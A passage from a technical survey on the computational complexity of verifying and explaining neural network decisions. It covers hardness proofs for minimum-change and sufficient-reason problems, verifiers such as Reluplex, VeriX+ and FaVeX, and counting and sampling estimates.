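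Estimating the minimum change to within any constant factor is also NP-hard. The minimum change for a network built from a formula is finite if the formula can be true and infinite if it can't, so any such estimate would be enough to tell whether the formula can be true.

When flipping a few inputs is enough to change a network's answer, trying every combination of that many inputs may still be practical. An image of 784 black-and-white pixels has about 80 million sets of three pixels, which a computer can check for a small network, but about 2 × 10²² sets of ten, which is too many to check.

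The bottom-up recurrence for OBDDs finds the minimum change in linear time. Barceló and colleagues show that it also works for free binary decision diagrams (FBDDs), which include all decision trees and in which different paths may test the inputs in different orders. The recurrence relies on no path testing the same input twice. Otherwise it might take the edge for A = 1 at one node and the edge for A = 0 further down, and count the flips along a path that no input can follow.

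| Question | One neuron | OBDD | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the output ever 1? | P | P | NP-complete |
| Is the output constant? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Do two of them agree on every input? | coNP-complete | P | coNP-complete |
| Can at most k flips change the output? | P | P | NP-complete |

### Inputs that are real numbers

Many networks take measurements as inputs, not yes/no facts. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied 45 such networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Their inputs include the speed and course of the aircraft and of any nearby intruder, and their output is advice on whether to turn. One property to check is that the output is always "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away.

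Such a property consists of linear conditions on the inputs and outputs. A program checks it by looking for a counterexample, which is an input that meets the input conditions, such as a distant intruder, but gives an output that the property forbids. Katz and colleagues stated that deciding whether such an input exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks. The result is correct, but their proof had gaps in both halves, which *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repairs.

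The proof of hardness has to rule out inputs between 0 and 1. The formula

(A ∨ B) ∧ (A ∨ ¬B) ∧ (¬A ∨ B) ∧ (¬A ∨ ¬B)

is false for every setting of A and B. Yet if we build its network as before and set A = B = ½, none of the four clause units is above 0, so the network outputs 1. Katz and colleagues tried to keep each input close to 0 or 1 by computing

relu(ε − x) + relu(x − 1 + ε)

for a very small ε and requiring the result to lie between 0 and ε. But at x = ½ both terms are 0, which the requirement allows.

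Sälzer and Lange use relu(½ − x) + relu(x − ½) instead. This is the distance of x from ½, and for x between 0 and 1 it reaches its maximum of ½ only when x is 0 or 1. They add up these distances for a formula's n variables and subtract the outputs of the clause units. The result is n/2 exactly when every input is 0 or 1 and no clause fails. For the three-clause formula above, the target is 1.5. The input (0, 1, 0) reaches it, while (1, 1, 1) gives 0.5 because one clause fails, and (½, ½, ½) gives 0. The network needs one hidden layer with nine units, two for each variable and one for each clause.

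### Why membership in NP needs an argument

With 0/1 inputs, the evidence for a yes-answer is n bits long and quick to check. For real-valued inputs, Katz and colleagues offered the input itself as evidence, but a real number can have infinitely many digits, so their argument doesn't show that short evidence always exists.

Sälzer and Lange instead use as evidence one bit for each ReLU, which records whether the ReLU is active (passes its sum on) or inactive (outputs 0). Once these bits are known, the remaining constraints are all linear. For example, if u₁ is active and u₂ and u₃ are inactive in the three-clause network, then u₁ = 1 − A − B and u₂ = u₃ = 0, under the conditions A + B ≤ 1, A ≤ C and B + C ≤ 1. Together with the property's own conditions, these form a linear program, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. A solvable linear program with rational coefficients also has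 a solution with a polynomial number of digits, so a short input exists after all.

The argument fails if the weights are uncertain too. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) considers networks whose units output their weighted sums unchanged. When the weights are known, a linear program can answer the usual verification questions about these networks. If each weight may vary within a range, however narrow, checking whether something can go wrong becomes complete for ∃ℝ, the class of problems equivalent to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This class contains NP and is probably larger. Polynomials arise because an uncertain weight in one layer multiplies a value that already depends on uncertain weights in the layer before. Solutions to such systems can be irrational, like the solutions of x² = 2, so short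 evidence may not exist.

### Simpler networks and transformers

Restricting the networks further does little to make their properties easier to check. Sälzer and Lange prove that checking them stays NP-hard even when every weight and bias is zero, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number, whatever the two fixed numbers are.

Restricting the inputs to a small region doesn't remove the hardness either. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, start from a graph whose edges have positive or negative whole-number weights, and ask whether the nodes can be split into two groups so that the edges between the groups have a positive total. This is NP-complete. Their network has an input xᵢ for each node and computes the sum, over all edges, of

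wᵢⱼ · (relu(xᵢ − xⱼ) + relu(xⱼ − xᵢ)),

which is the edge's weight times the distance between its two inputs. Setting one group to 1 and the other to 0 makes the output equal to the total for that split. They show that the network has a positive output somewhere exactly when some split has a positive total.

This network has no biases, so halving all the inputs halves the output and keeps its sign. If the output is positive anywhere, it is also positive at points arbitrarily close to zero, and adding biases can centre the same behaviour on any other point. Checking whether the output stays below a limit is therefore coNP-hard on any region that contains a ball, however small. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that approximating a ReLU network's largest output to within any constant factor is also NP-hard.

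Transformers, the networks behind most language models, read sequences of any length. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied whether a given transformer encoder, which classifies texts, accepts at least one text. For the idealised encoders common in theoretical work, this question is undecidable: no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. If we ask only about texts of up to n symbols, and allow time polynomial in n, the question is NP-complete.

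For encoders that store each number in a fixed number of bits, as real computers do, the question is decidable even without a length limit, but it is NEXPTIME-hard. NEXPTIME is the counterpart of NP with exponential instead of polynomial time, and it provably contains problems outside NP. So no polynomial-time method can answer the question for these encoders, even if P = NP.

### Asking only about realistic inputs

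The nearest input that changes a network's answer may be unrealistic, such as a digit with a few scattered pixels switched on. Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024), in *Hard to Explain*, study explanations that ignore such inputs. A second model, the detector, classifies inputs as realistic or not, and minimum change is then the fewest flips that produce a realistic input with a different output.

Counting only the inputs that a detector accepts can make the problem harder, because the detector is itself a model and its difficulty carries over. Suppose the classifier is a single neuron that outputs 1 only when every input is 0, and the detector is the vertex-cover network. Starting from the all-zero input, any flip changes the classifier's output, so the task is to find the nearest input that the detector accepts, which is the smallest vertex cover. With a ReLU network as the detector, minimum change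 is therefore NP-complete even for perceptrons and decision trees, for which it otherwise takes polynomial time.

For perceptrons, the problem is NP-complete even if the detector is only another perceptron. Suppose the classifier outputs 1 when 3A + 5B + 7C ≥ 8, and the detector accepts an input as realistic when 3A + 5B + 7C ≤ 8. A realistic input with output 1 must have a sum of exactly 8. Reaching one from the all-zero input takes at least two flips, A and B. If both thresholds are 9 instead, no such input exists. Two perceptrons can require the sum to equal any chosen target in this way, which gives a version of subset sum. The hardness depends on weights with many digits. If the weights are small whole numbers, a program can keep a table of the fewest flips needed to reach each pair of running totals, one for each perceptron.

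Two decision trees avoid this difficulty, because attaching a copy of one to each leaf of the other gives a single tree of manageable size. Amir and colleagues state that FBDDs can be combined in the same way, but this can't be true in general unless P = NP. If the detector and the classifier are OBDDs with different variable orders, checking whether any realistic input gets the other output amounts to the implication test that Darwiche and Marquis list as intractable.

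A detector trained on real data might still accept a set of inputs that is easy to search.

### Are the hard networks artificial?

Hardness results describe the worst case, so trained networks, which aren't built from formulas, may all be easy cases. The restrictions above don't rule this out, because they show only that networks with one hidden layer and ordinary weights can be hard, not that they usually are.

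A more specific version of the objection is that the constructions rely on exact coincidences, which the slightest noise in the weights would destroy. This is true for the majority question about a single neuron. The PARTITION neuron is hard because some sums may be exactly zero, and adding continuous random noise to the weights makes that almost impossible. Noise has also explained why the simplex method for linear programs is fast in practice, even though it takes exponential time on specially built examples. After small random changes to those examples, it takes polynomial time on average.

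*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) studies networks that an adversary chooses before independent random noise is added to every weight and bias. It shows that no exact verifier can have polynomial expected running time on all such networks, unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. This holds for networks with one hidden layer, at most three inputs to each hidden unit, weights between −1 and 1, and noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, about 0.0005.

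The proof relies on the fact that it is NP-hard to tell a 3-SAT formula whose clauses can all be true together from one in which at most nine tenths of them can. The output of Soltanalian's network rises by ⅓ for each true clause, so with 120 clauses its largest output is 40 in the first case and at most 36 in the second. A threshold of 38 separates the two with a margin of 2 on each side. The margin grows in proportion to the number of clauses, m. The total effect of the noise also grows with m, but more slowly, and the probability that noise changes the answer is at most e^(−m/8).

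Soltanalian says explicitly that the theorem is not a prediction about networks trained on real data. The adversary chooses the network, and the noise only perturbs it. Training might produce large margins or other structure that a verifier could use.

Evidence on trained networks comes from running verifiers on them. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so trying every combination of active and inactive units would require solving up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, linear programs. Katz and colleagues avoid most of this by extending the simplex method. Their program, Reluplex, stores two values for each ReLU, one before and one after the cut-off at 0, and at first allows them to be inconsistent. It then repairs the inconsistencies one at a time, and considers the active and inactive cases separately only when a ReLU needs repeated repairs. It also derives bounds on the values, which often show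 that a unit can only be active or only inactive. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to prove several properties of the networks, which were about ten times larger than any that earlier methods had verified.

Tools have since become able to handle much larger networks, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* describes anything above a few million neurons as still a challenge in 2025. Difficulty also depends on whether a small change to an input can alter the network's answer. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) points out that when such a change exists, a quick gradient-guided search often finds it. Cases where none exists tend to be harder, because the verifier has to prove its absence.

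Mistakes are also hardest to notice in those cases, since there is no counterexample to check. When verifiers disagree because of rounding, the annual competition for these tools decides by majority vote. *Stress-Testing* therefore generates test networks of adjustable difficulty whose robustness has been proven mathematically, so that developers can compare a verifier's answer with the correct one.

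## Finding reasons for one decision: checking, minimal, shortest and probable reasons

The flipped input is enough to show that a few flips change a network's answer. A sufficient reason is harder to demonstrate, because the answer must stay the same for every way of filling in the other inputs. A single neuron's weights show which completion is the worst, so only that one needs checking. This shortcut isn't available for a network, and Barceló and colleagues prove that checking a proposed reason is coNP-complete for ReLU networks. The problem is hard even when the proposed reason is the empty set, which is sufficient exactly when the network is constant, because deciding whether a network is constant is already coNP-complete.

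Checking a reason is easy for decision trees and FBDDs, because a program only has to confirm that every leaf still reachable with the fixed values gives the same answer.

### Dropping inputs one at a time

Someone who can check whether a reason is sufficient can also find a minimal one. They start with all the values fixed and drop them one at a time, putting a value back if the rest are no longer sufficient. The same method finds a minimal global reason.

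As an example, take a network with the hidden units

u₁ = relu(B − C − A) and u₂ = relu(C − B − A),

which outputs 1 when −u₁ − u₂ ≥ 0. It outputs 1 if A is 1 or if B and C are equal. No single neuron can do this, because with A = 0 it would have to compute the opposite of "exclusive or". Suppose all three inputs are 1, so that the output is 1, and try to drop A, then B, then C.

| Value to drop | Values still fixed | Completion that gives 0 | Decision |
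|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 | B = 1, C = 1 | none | leave A out |
| B = 1 | C = 1 | A = 0, B = 0 | put B back |
| C = 1 | B = 1 | A = 0, C = 0 | put C back |

The result is the reason B = 1, C = 1. If we instead try dropping C first, then B, then A, we can drop both C and B, which leaves A = 1. Both reasons are minimal, but only A = 1 is minimum, so the order can affect the size of the reason we find.

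One pass is enough because a sufficient reason stays sufficient when more values are fixed. If B cannot be dropped while C is fixed, it cannot be dropped later, when fewer values are fixed. The method therefore takes n checks for n inputs. For a neuron or a decision tree, each check is fast, so the whole procedure is too. For a network, each check is coNP-complete. No other method can avoid the difficulty altogether, because the minimal reason is empty exactly when the network is constant, and deciding whether it is constant is also hard.

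### The shortest reason

Finding a minimum reason requires choosing a set of input values and checking that the set is sufficient. Both tasks are easy for a single neuron, where ranking the inputs gives the best set directly.

For a decision tree, only checking is easy. Suppose a tree tests C and then D. If both are 1, it outputs the value of S, and otherwise it outputs the value of A. When all four inputs are 1, A and S together are a sufficient reason, because the tree outputs one or the other and both are 1. C, D and S together are also a sufficient reason. Both reasons are minimal, although the second has three inputs instead of two.

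Barceló and colleagues use larger trees of this kind to prove that deciding whether a tree has a reason with at most k parts is NP-complete. They start from a graph whose edges are arrows that never form a cycle. A set of nodes is a dominating set if every node outside it has an arrow from a node inside it, and deciding whether there is one with at most k nodes is NP-complete. Their tree has an input for each node, and tests each node before any node with an arrow into it. It continues as long as the values are 1. At the first 0, it outputs 1 if any node with an arrow into that node is 1, and 0 otherwise. For the all-1 input, a set of values is a sufficient reason exactly when its nodes form a dominating set. The four-input tree comes from a graph with arrows from S to A, A to C and A to D.

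For a neural network, even checking that k given values are sufficient, meaning that every completion keeps the output, is coNP-complete. Barceló and colleagues prove that deciding whether a sufficient set of k values exists is Σ2p-complete.

Their reduction starts from a problem that Umans had shown to be Σ2p-complete. It concerns a formula made of terms joined by "or", such as

z ∨ (a ∧ b),

and asks whether at most k of the values in the last term are enough to make the whole formula true. Here the last term requires a = 1 and b = 1, and for k = 1 the answer is no, because neither value is enough without the other. Turning the formula into a network and asking for a one-part reason doesn't quite work, though. The input has to give z some value too, and if that value is 1, then z = 1 is a one-part reason that the original problem doesn't allow. (Choosing z = 0 avoids the problem in this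 formula but not in every formula.)

The solution is to make k + 1 copies of the formula, each with its own copy of every variable outside the last term, and to require all the copies to be true. For k = 1, this gives

(z₁ ∨ (a ∧ b)) ∧ (z₂ ∨ (a ∧ b)).

Fixing z₁ now leaves the other bracket unsettled. In general, a reason with k parts can't have a separate part for each of the k + 1 copies, so it must settle at least one copy using only values from the last term.

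| Task for one decision | One neuron | Decision tree or FBDD | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a proposed reason | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Find a minimal reason | polynomial time | polynomial time | n coNP-complete checks |
| Is there a reason with at most k parts? | P | NP-complete | Σ2p-complete |

Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, extend the network results to inputs that are real numbers. They also consider a much weaker kind of reason, where the answer only has to stay the same when the other inputs are replaced with fixed baseline values, such as all black for an image. Checking such a reason takes a single run of the network, but finding the shortest one is still NP-complete because it involves choosing which inputs to include.

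Even finding a reason close to the shortest length is hard. Bassan, Eliav and Gur prove that getting within a factor of about √n of the shortest length is Σ2p-hard for ordinary reasons. For baseline reasons, getting within a factor of n^(1−ε) is NP-hard for every ε above 0. Returning the whole input, which explains nothing, always achieves a factor of n, so unless P = NP, no fast method does much better in the worst case.

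### Reasons that hold with high probability

A sufficient reason must hold for every completion, including absurd ones, so it can be very long. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019) relaxes this requirement. It fixes a set of input values, fills in the other inputs with random 0s and 1s, and requires the output to stay the same with probability at least δ.

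In the four-input tree, fixing A = 1 keeps the output at 1 for seven of the eight completions, so A = 1 alone is a reason with δ = ⅞. Fixing C = 1 as well lowers the share to three quarters, because the tree is then more likely to output S, which is still random. A set of values can therefore fall below the threshold δ even when a smaller set inside it meets the threshold, so dropping inputs one at a time may stop too early. Arenas and colleagues proved in 2022 that finding a minimal reason of this kind is NP-hard even for decision trees, for which minimal sufficient reasons are easy to find.

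Wäldchen and colleagues show that, for general Boolean functions and so for networks, deciding whether a probable reason with at most k parts exists is NP^PP-complete whenever ½ ≤ δ < 1. The NP part comes from choosing the set, and the PP part from counting the completions. They prove hardness by reducing from E-MajSAT, which asks whether some setting of a formula's first variables makes it true for more than half of the settings of the rest.

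The main obstacle is that E-MajSAT lets us choose the values of variables, while a reason can only keep or release the values the input already has. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore give each of those variables u a twin v, and use an input where u is 0 and v is 1. Keeping u means choosing 0, and keeping v means choosing 1. The released twin is random and may differ from the kept one. If any pair differs, an extra random input determines whether the output is flipped, so 0 and 1 are equally likely. Only the cases where every pair agrees can therefore make one output more likely than the other, and in those cases the formula is evaluated with the chosen values.

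Part of this difficulty is artificial, because it comes from shares extremely close to δ. Wäldchen and colleagues remove this part by allowing a margin γ. The method must answer yes if some set of k values reaches δ and no if none reaches even δ − γ, but in between it may give either answer. Random sampling can then check a given set. With γ = 0.1, 220 random completions are enough to be right with probability at least two thirds, regardless of the number of inputs, and more samples make errors less likely.

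The choice of set remains hard, even approximately. To show this, they take a logical formula Φ and build a function that outputs 1 in either of two ways:

- Φ is true when each of its variables is replaced by the AND of several copies
- a long list of extra inputs are all 1.

The input to explain is all 1s. Suppose Φ has 10 variables with seven copies each, and there are 10,002 extra inputs. If some setting makes Φ true, we can fix all the copies of the variables that are 1 in that setting, which takes at most 70 fixed values. Each of the other variables is the AND of seven random bits, which is 0 with probability 127/128, so Φ is true with probability above 0.9. If no setting makes Φ true, the output can be 1 only when all the extra inputs are 1. Fixing 10,000 values leaves at least two extra inputs random, so the output is 1 with probability at most a quarter.

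A method that could tell whether the shortest reason has about 70 parts or more than 10,000 would therefore solve SAT. The list can be made longer, so unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always approximate the shortest length to within a factor of d^(1−α), where d is the number of inputs and α is any number above 0. Wäldchen and colleagues stress that this is a worst-case result. The hard functions contain an AND of thousands of inputs, and a trained classifier is unlikely to resemble them.

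### Why averages over many decisions are easier

*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) attributes much of this difficulty to explaining a single decision. It treats each kind of explanation as a search for a small set of inputs for which a value v reaches the threshold δ. For one decision, v is the probability that the output stays the same when those inputs are fixed. The global version averages this probability over all decisions.

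The table compares the two for the four-input tree, with all input settings equally likely.

| Inputs fixed | Value for the all-ones input | Average over all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| A, C | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| A, C, D | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| A, C, D, S | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The average never falls as more inputs are fixed, a property called monotonicity. Cases with the same values for the fixed inputs form a group. If a fraction p of a group has output 1, two random cases from it have the same output with probability p² + (1 − p)². Fixing one more input splits the group into smaller groups whose fractions average out to p. Because the curve p² + (1 − p)² bends upwards, its average over the smaller groups is at least its value at p.

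When monotonicity holds, dropping inputs one at a time again gives a minimal set, and it takes polynomial time if v is quick to compute. Computing v is quick for decision trees with independent inputs, and for any model, including a large network, if the probabilities come from a fixed dataset instead of all possible inputs. The single-decision version stays NP-hard for networks even with a fixed dataset.

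However, the guarantee covers only the dataset. If no two rows have the same values for the chosen inputs, each row matches only itself, and the set of inputs counts as fully sufficient whatever the model does elsewhere. An average also doesn't explain why the program rejected a particular applicant.

How well a program can approximate the smallest set also depends on whether the value is submodular, meaning each input adds less as the set grows, or supermodular, meaning each input adds more. When the inputs are independent, the global value for sufficient reasons is supermodular. For example, if the output is 1 when B and C are equal, fixing B alone adds nothing, but fixing both B and C determines the output. A greedy program, which always adds the input with the largest immediate gain, can overlook such pairs.

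Contrastive reasons, sets of inputs that change the output when they take new random values, have a submodular global value. The greedy program's answer is therefore within a factor of the best answer, and that factor grows with the logarithm of the dataset's size. For sufficient reasons, the factor also depends on how strongly the inputs reinforce each other. For a single decision, Bassan, Huang and Katz show that no bounded factor is possible unless P = NP, even if the dataset has only one row. Their positive results on approximation assume that inputs are independent, which is seldom true of real data.

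### How a verifier checks a reason

Tools that explain single decisions with guarantees still drop inputs one at a time and use a neural network verifier for each check. For images, they usually let each free pixel change by at most ε, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, rather than take any value. This makes the checks easier and the reasons shorter, but the guarantee covers only images close to the original.

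A verifier first calculates bounds on each unit's output as the free inputs vary. In the three-input network, suppose the proposed reason is A = 1, and B and C can be anything from 0 to 1. Then B − C − A and C − B − A both lie between −2 and 0, so u₁ and u₂ are 0 and the output is always 1. The bounds alone prove that A = 1 is sufficient. If the proposed reason is C = 1, the bounds show only that u₂ lies between 0 and 1, which isn't enough to determine whether C = 1 is sufficient. The verifier then looks for a counterexample and finds A = B = 0.

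When the bounds are inconclusive and the search finds nothing, the verifier splits a ReLU into its active and inactive cases, as Reluplex sometimes does. Each case has tighter bounds, but the number of cases can double with every split. Verifiers therefore stop after a time limit and may return "unknown". If so, an explanation tool has to keep the input in the reason, which is still sufficient but may no longer be minimal.

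Some tools instead translate the whole network into constraints for a general-purpose solver, with a yes/no variable recording whether each ReLU is active. *Comparing Neural Network Encodings for Logic-based Explainability* (2025) tests two such translations on networks with one or two hidden layers. Computing a reason took about as long with either translation, but one was much faster to build. Calculating bounds beforehand also helps, because a ReLU that is always active or always inactive within those bounds needs no yes/no variable. In experiments from 2026, removing these variables and tightening the remaining bounds cut explanation time by up to 89%, and larger networks benefited most.

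### VeriX+: a better order and fewer checks

*Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriX+, which improves on VeriX, an earlier tool that checks the inputs one by one. VeriX+ first lets each input vary by ε on its own and calculates a lower bound on the predicted class's score. It then tries to drop the inputs with the highest bounds first, since they seem to matter least.

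It also tries to drop many inputs with a single check. If half of the inputs can vary together without changing the answer, it drops that half. If not, it splits that half in two and tries again. This takes two checks when every input is irrelevant but about 1.5n when every input matters, more than the n checks of the simple method. Within each check, it compares the predicted class with the most likely rival first, because that comparison is the most likely to fail and make the others unnecessary.

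The table gives averages over test inputs. The traffic signs come from the standard GTSRB dataset, and CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs with 1,024 pixels each.

| Network and data | VeriX: size of reason | VeriX: seconds | VeriX+: size of reason | VeriX+: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 187 pixels | 92 | 180 pixels | 28 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 106 pixels | 439 | 101 pixels | 42 |
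| Convolutional, traffic signs | 569 pixels | 1,898 | 356 pixels | 251 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 665 pixels | 1,617 | 554 pixels | 371 |
| Transformer, aircraft taxiing | 150 pixels | 749 | 91 pixels | 378 |
| Transformer, film reviews | 20 tokens | 161 | 15 tokens | 37 |

The better order makes the reasons smaller, and testing in batches accounts for most of the time saved. The figures for film reviews look better than they should because Wu and colleagues left out reviews whose reasons had 50 or more tokens (words or parts of words). A reason of 554 pixels is more than half of a CIFAR-10 image, even though the pixels could change by only 1%.

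If the verifier settles every check, VeriX+ guarantees a minimal reason. Otherwise, it guarantees only a sufficient one. It doesn't look for a shortest reason, which could require searching through exponentially many minimal ones. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it can't yet handle large language models.

Training also affects the size of a network's reasons. For digits it classified correctly, a fully connected MNIST network had reasons averaging 177 pixels after ordinary training and 128 after adversarial training, which uses images altered to mislead the network. These averages exclude images that need no fixed pixels because no change within ε affects the answer. Such images made up 4% of the correctly classified digits after ordinary training and 52% after adversarial training.

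### FaVeX: networks too large to settle every check

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) describes FaVeX, which reuses work between checks. Consecutive checks differ by only one or a few inputs, so a way of splitting the ReLUs that worked for one check often works for the next. When FaVeX looks for a counterexample, it starts from the point that came closest to being one in the previous check and changes only the newly released inputs. It also stops testing inputs in batches once a single input fails, because by then it has usually found most of the irrelevant inputs.

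These changes make a large difference on small networks. All three methods in the table use the same verifier and produce reasons of almost the same size.

| ReLUs | Data | One by one | Batches | FaVeX | Size of reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | MNIST | 183 s | 65 s | 21 s | 71 pixels |
| 100 | Traffic signs | 688 s | 477 s | 30 s | 287 pixels |
| 100 | CIFAR-10 | 468 s | 198 s | 14 s | 204 pixels |

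De Palma and colleagues also tested a seven-layer convolutional network with 17 million parameters and about 230,000 ReLUs. With a limit of 60 seconds per check, finding an ordinary reason took four hours per image on MNIST and seven on CIFAR-10. The reasons contained an average of 452 pixels on MNIST and 731 on CIFAR-10. The verifier found no counterexample for any of these pixels, and each was included only because its check ran out of time.

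They therefore propose a different kind of reason, in which pixels with an "unknown" result form a separate group. When FaVeX tests later pixels, it lets the unknown ones vary too, so the search for counterexamples covers more inputs. On MNIST this took 74 minutes per image. The average reason had 457 pixels, and FaVeX found counterexamples for 207 of them. On CIFAR-10 it took 109 minutes per image, and FaVeX found counterexamples for 467 of the 733 pixels in the average reason. These are averages over only three images per dataset.

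A counterexample of this kind doesn't prove that the pixel is needed, as an example from De Palma and colleagues shows. Their small network classifies breast tumours from nine measurements. The ordinary method gives measurements 6, 7 and 9 as the reason, with 7 and 9 included because of timeouts. The new method puts 7 in the unknown group and finds counterexamples for 6, 8 and 9. But the ordinary method had already proved that 8 can vary as long as 6, 7 and 9 are fixed. The new reason is therefore sufficient but not minimal, although under their definition the verifier should be unable to release any input in it.

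### Networks trained to give their own reasons

Bassan, Eliav and Gur avoid these searches by training a network to output a reason along with its answer. The network scores each input between 0 and 1, and the inputs that score at least 0.5 form the reason. During training, every example goes through the network twice. The second time, only the inputs in the reason keep their values. Training penalises the network for wrong answers, for changing its answer on the second pass, and for long reasons.

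The replacement values can be a fixed baseline, random values, or values chosen by an attack designed to change the answer. With attacks of up to ε = 0.12, the reasons for MNIST digits covered 1.4% of the image, or about 11 pixels, and a further attack failed to change the answer for 99.3% of the test images. With ResNet-50, a larger network, the reasons for ImageNet photographs covered 0.5% of the image, but only 81% of them withstood the attack. Accuracy rose slightly on MNIST and fell by 4.7 percentage points on ImageNet.

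Producing a reason takes a fraction of a millisecond for images, whereas the existing approximate methods tested on ImageNet took two to four minutes. The trained reasons were not always shorter. For film reviews, they covered 29% of the text with baseline replacement and 50% with random replacement. Anchors, an established method, used only about 1% of the text, but its reasons were valid much less often.

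The reasons these networks produce aren't guaranteed to be sufficient or minimal. A failed attack doesn't prove that no harmful change exists, and training doesn't ensure that every pixel in a reason is necessary. If the network is small enough for a verifier to finish, the verifier could prove such a reason sufficient with one check, while VeriX+ and FaVeX may need hundreds of checks to find a sufficient reason.

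## Counting inputs and computing Shapley values

A single counterexample refutes a proposed sufficient reason, but the reason might fail for one completion in a billion or for half of them. Measuring how often it fails means counting the counterexamples, which can be hard even when finding one is easy.

### Counting for one neuron

One pass through a step neuron's weights finds an input that makes it output 1, if one exists. Barceló and colleagues prove that counting all such inputs is #P-complete. They start from the counting version of the knapsack problem, which asks how many selections from a list of n whole numbers add up to at most k. With the numbers as weights and k + 1 as the threshold, the neuron outputs 0 exactly when the selected numbers add up to at most k. Subtracting the number of inputs that give 1 from 2ⁿ therefore solves the knapsack problem.

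For the numbers 3, 5 and 7 and k = 8, the neuron 3A + 5B + 7C ≥ 9 outputs 1 on three of its eight input settings, so the other five selections, including the empty one, total at most 8. For k = 7, only four selections fit, because 3 + 5 is exactly 8. Subtracting the knapsack count for k − 1 from the count for k therefore gives the number of selections that total exactly k. Counting those selections is #P-complete, so counting knapsack selections is too.

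The hardness again depends on numbers with many digits. If the weights are small whole numbers, one pass over the neuron's OBDD gives the count, and Barceló and colleagues describe a simpler table. Let J be the neuron's largest possible sum. Moving an input away from its best value lowers the sum by the absolute value of its weight, so the neuron outputs 1 exactly when these losses add up to at most J − T. This turns counting for any neuron into a knapsack problem, even if some weights are negative. If some inputs are fixed, their contribution is subtracted from the threshold.

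Let N(i, c) be the number of settings of the first i inputs whose losses add up to at most c. Then

N(i, c) = N(i − 1, c) + N(i − 1, c − |wᵢ|),

where the last term is 0 if c is smaller than |wᵢ|. For the neuron 3A + B + 2C ≥ 3, J is 6 and the losses may add up to at most 3.

| Inputs included | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A, B | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
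| A, B, C | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The last cell again gives a count of five. The table has n + 1 rows and J − T + 1 columns, so this method takes pseudo-polynomial time.

When the weights have many digits, a program can still approximate the count to within any chosen percentage, in polynomial time and without randomness. Barceló and colleagues take this result from work on the knapsack problem by Gopalan and colleagues (2011). One way is to invert the table so that it records the smallest loss that allows a given number of settings. The number of settings runs from 1 to 2ⁿ, but the program keeps only some of these values, spaced by a factor of about 1 + ε/n, much as Chubarian and Turán space the thresholds in their approximate diagrams. The number of entries then doesn't depend on the length of the weights.

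Such an estimate doesn't answer the majority question, because an error of 1% is enough to hide the PARTITION neuron's tiny majority.

### Counting for a network

A network built from a logical formula outputs 1 on exactly the settings that make the formula true. Counting those settings is #SAT, so counting completions is #P-complete for networks. It remains #P-complete even when the weights are small, because the clause networks described earlier use only weights of −1, 0 and 1.

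The same translation turns MajSAT into the question of whether a network outputs 1 on more than half of its inputs. That question is therefore PP-complete for networks, but for a single neuron it is in NP.

A fast method for either counting the inputs on which a network outputs 1 or deciding whether they are a majority would give a fast method for the other. Suppose a network with n inputs outputs 1 on c settings of those inputs. To find c using majority questions, we add one more input, s. When s is 1, the new network behaves like the old one. When s is 0, it outputs 1 if the other inputs, read as a binary number, are below t, which a single neuron can check. The new network outputs 1 on c + t of its 2ⁿ⁺¹ settings, which is more than half exactly when c + t is greater than 2ⁿ. We can find c with about n + 1 majority questions by repeatedly halving the range of possible values for t. For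 the three-clause network, which has three inputs, the answer is no for t = 6 and yes for t = 7, so c is 2.

The count for a neural network can't be approximated efficiently either, because an estimate within a constant factor would show whether the count is zero, which would solve SAT. Barceló and colleagues note that even an efficient randomised approximation is impossible unless NP equals RP, the class of problems that fast randomised algorithms can solve without ever giving a wrong yes.

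Even estimating the count roughly is hard. Given a formula, we can add ten inputs that it ignores and build a network that outputs 1 if the formula is true or if every input is 1. If the formula can't be true, the network's count is 1. Otherwise it is at least 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and for the three-clause formula it is 2,049. An estimate within a factor of 30 of the true count would distinguish the two cases and so solve SAT. With more added inputs, even a less accurate estimate would be enough.

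### Estimating the share by sampling

Random sampling can estimate the share of inputs on which a network outputs 1, provided that a fixed additive error is acceptable. We run the network on m random inputs and take the share of 1s. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent samples, this differs from the true share by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2ε²m). To keep that probability below δ, it is enough to take

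m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Estimating to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes ln(40)/0.0002, or 18,445, samples, whether the network has 20 inputs or 20,000. Reducing the risk of a larger error from 5% to one in a million raises the number only to about 72,500, but making the error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many samples.

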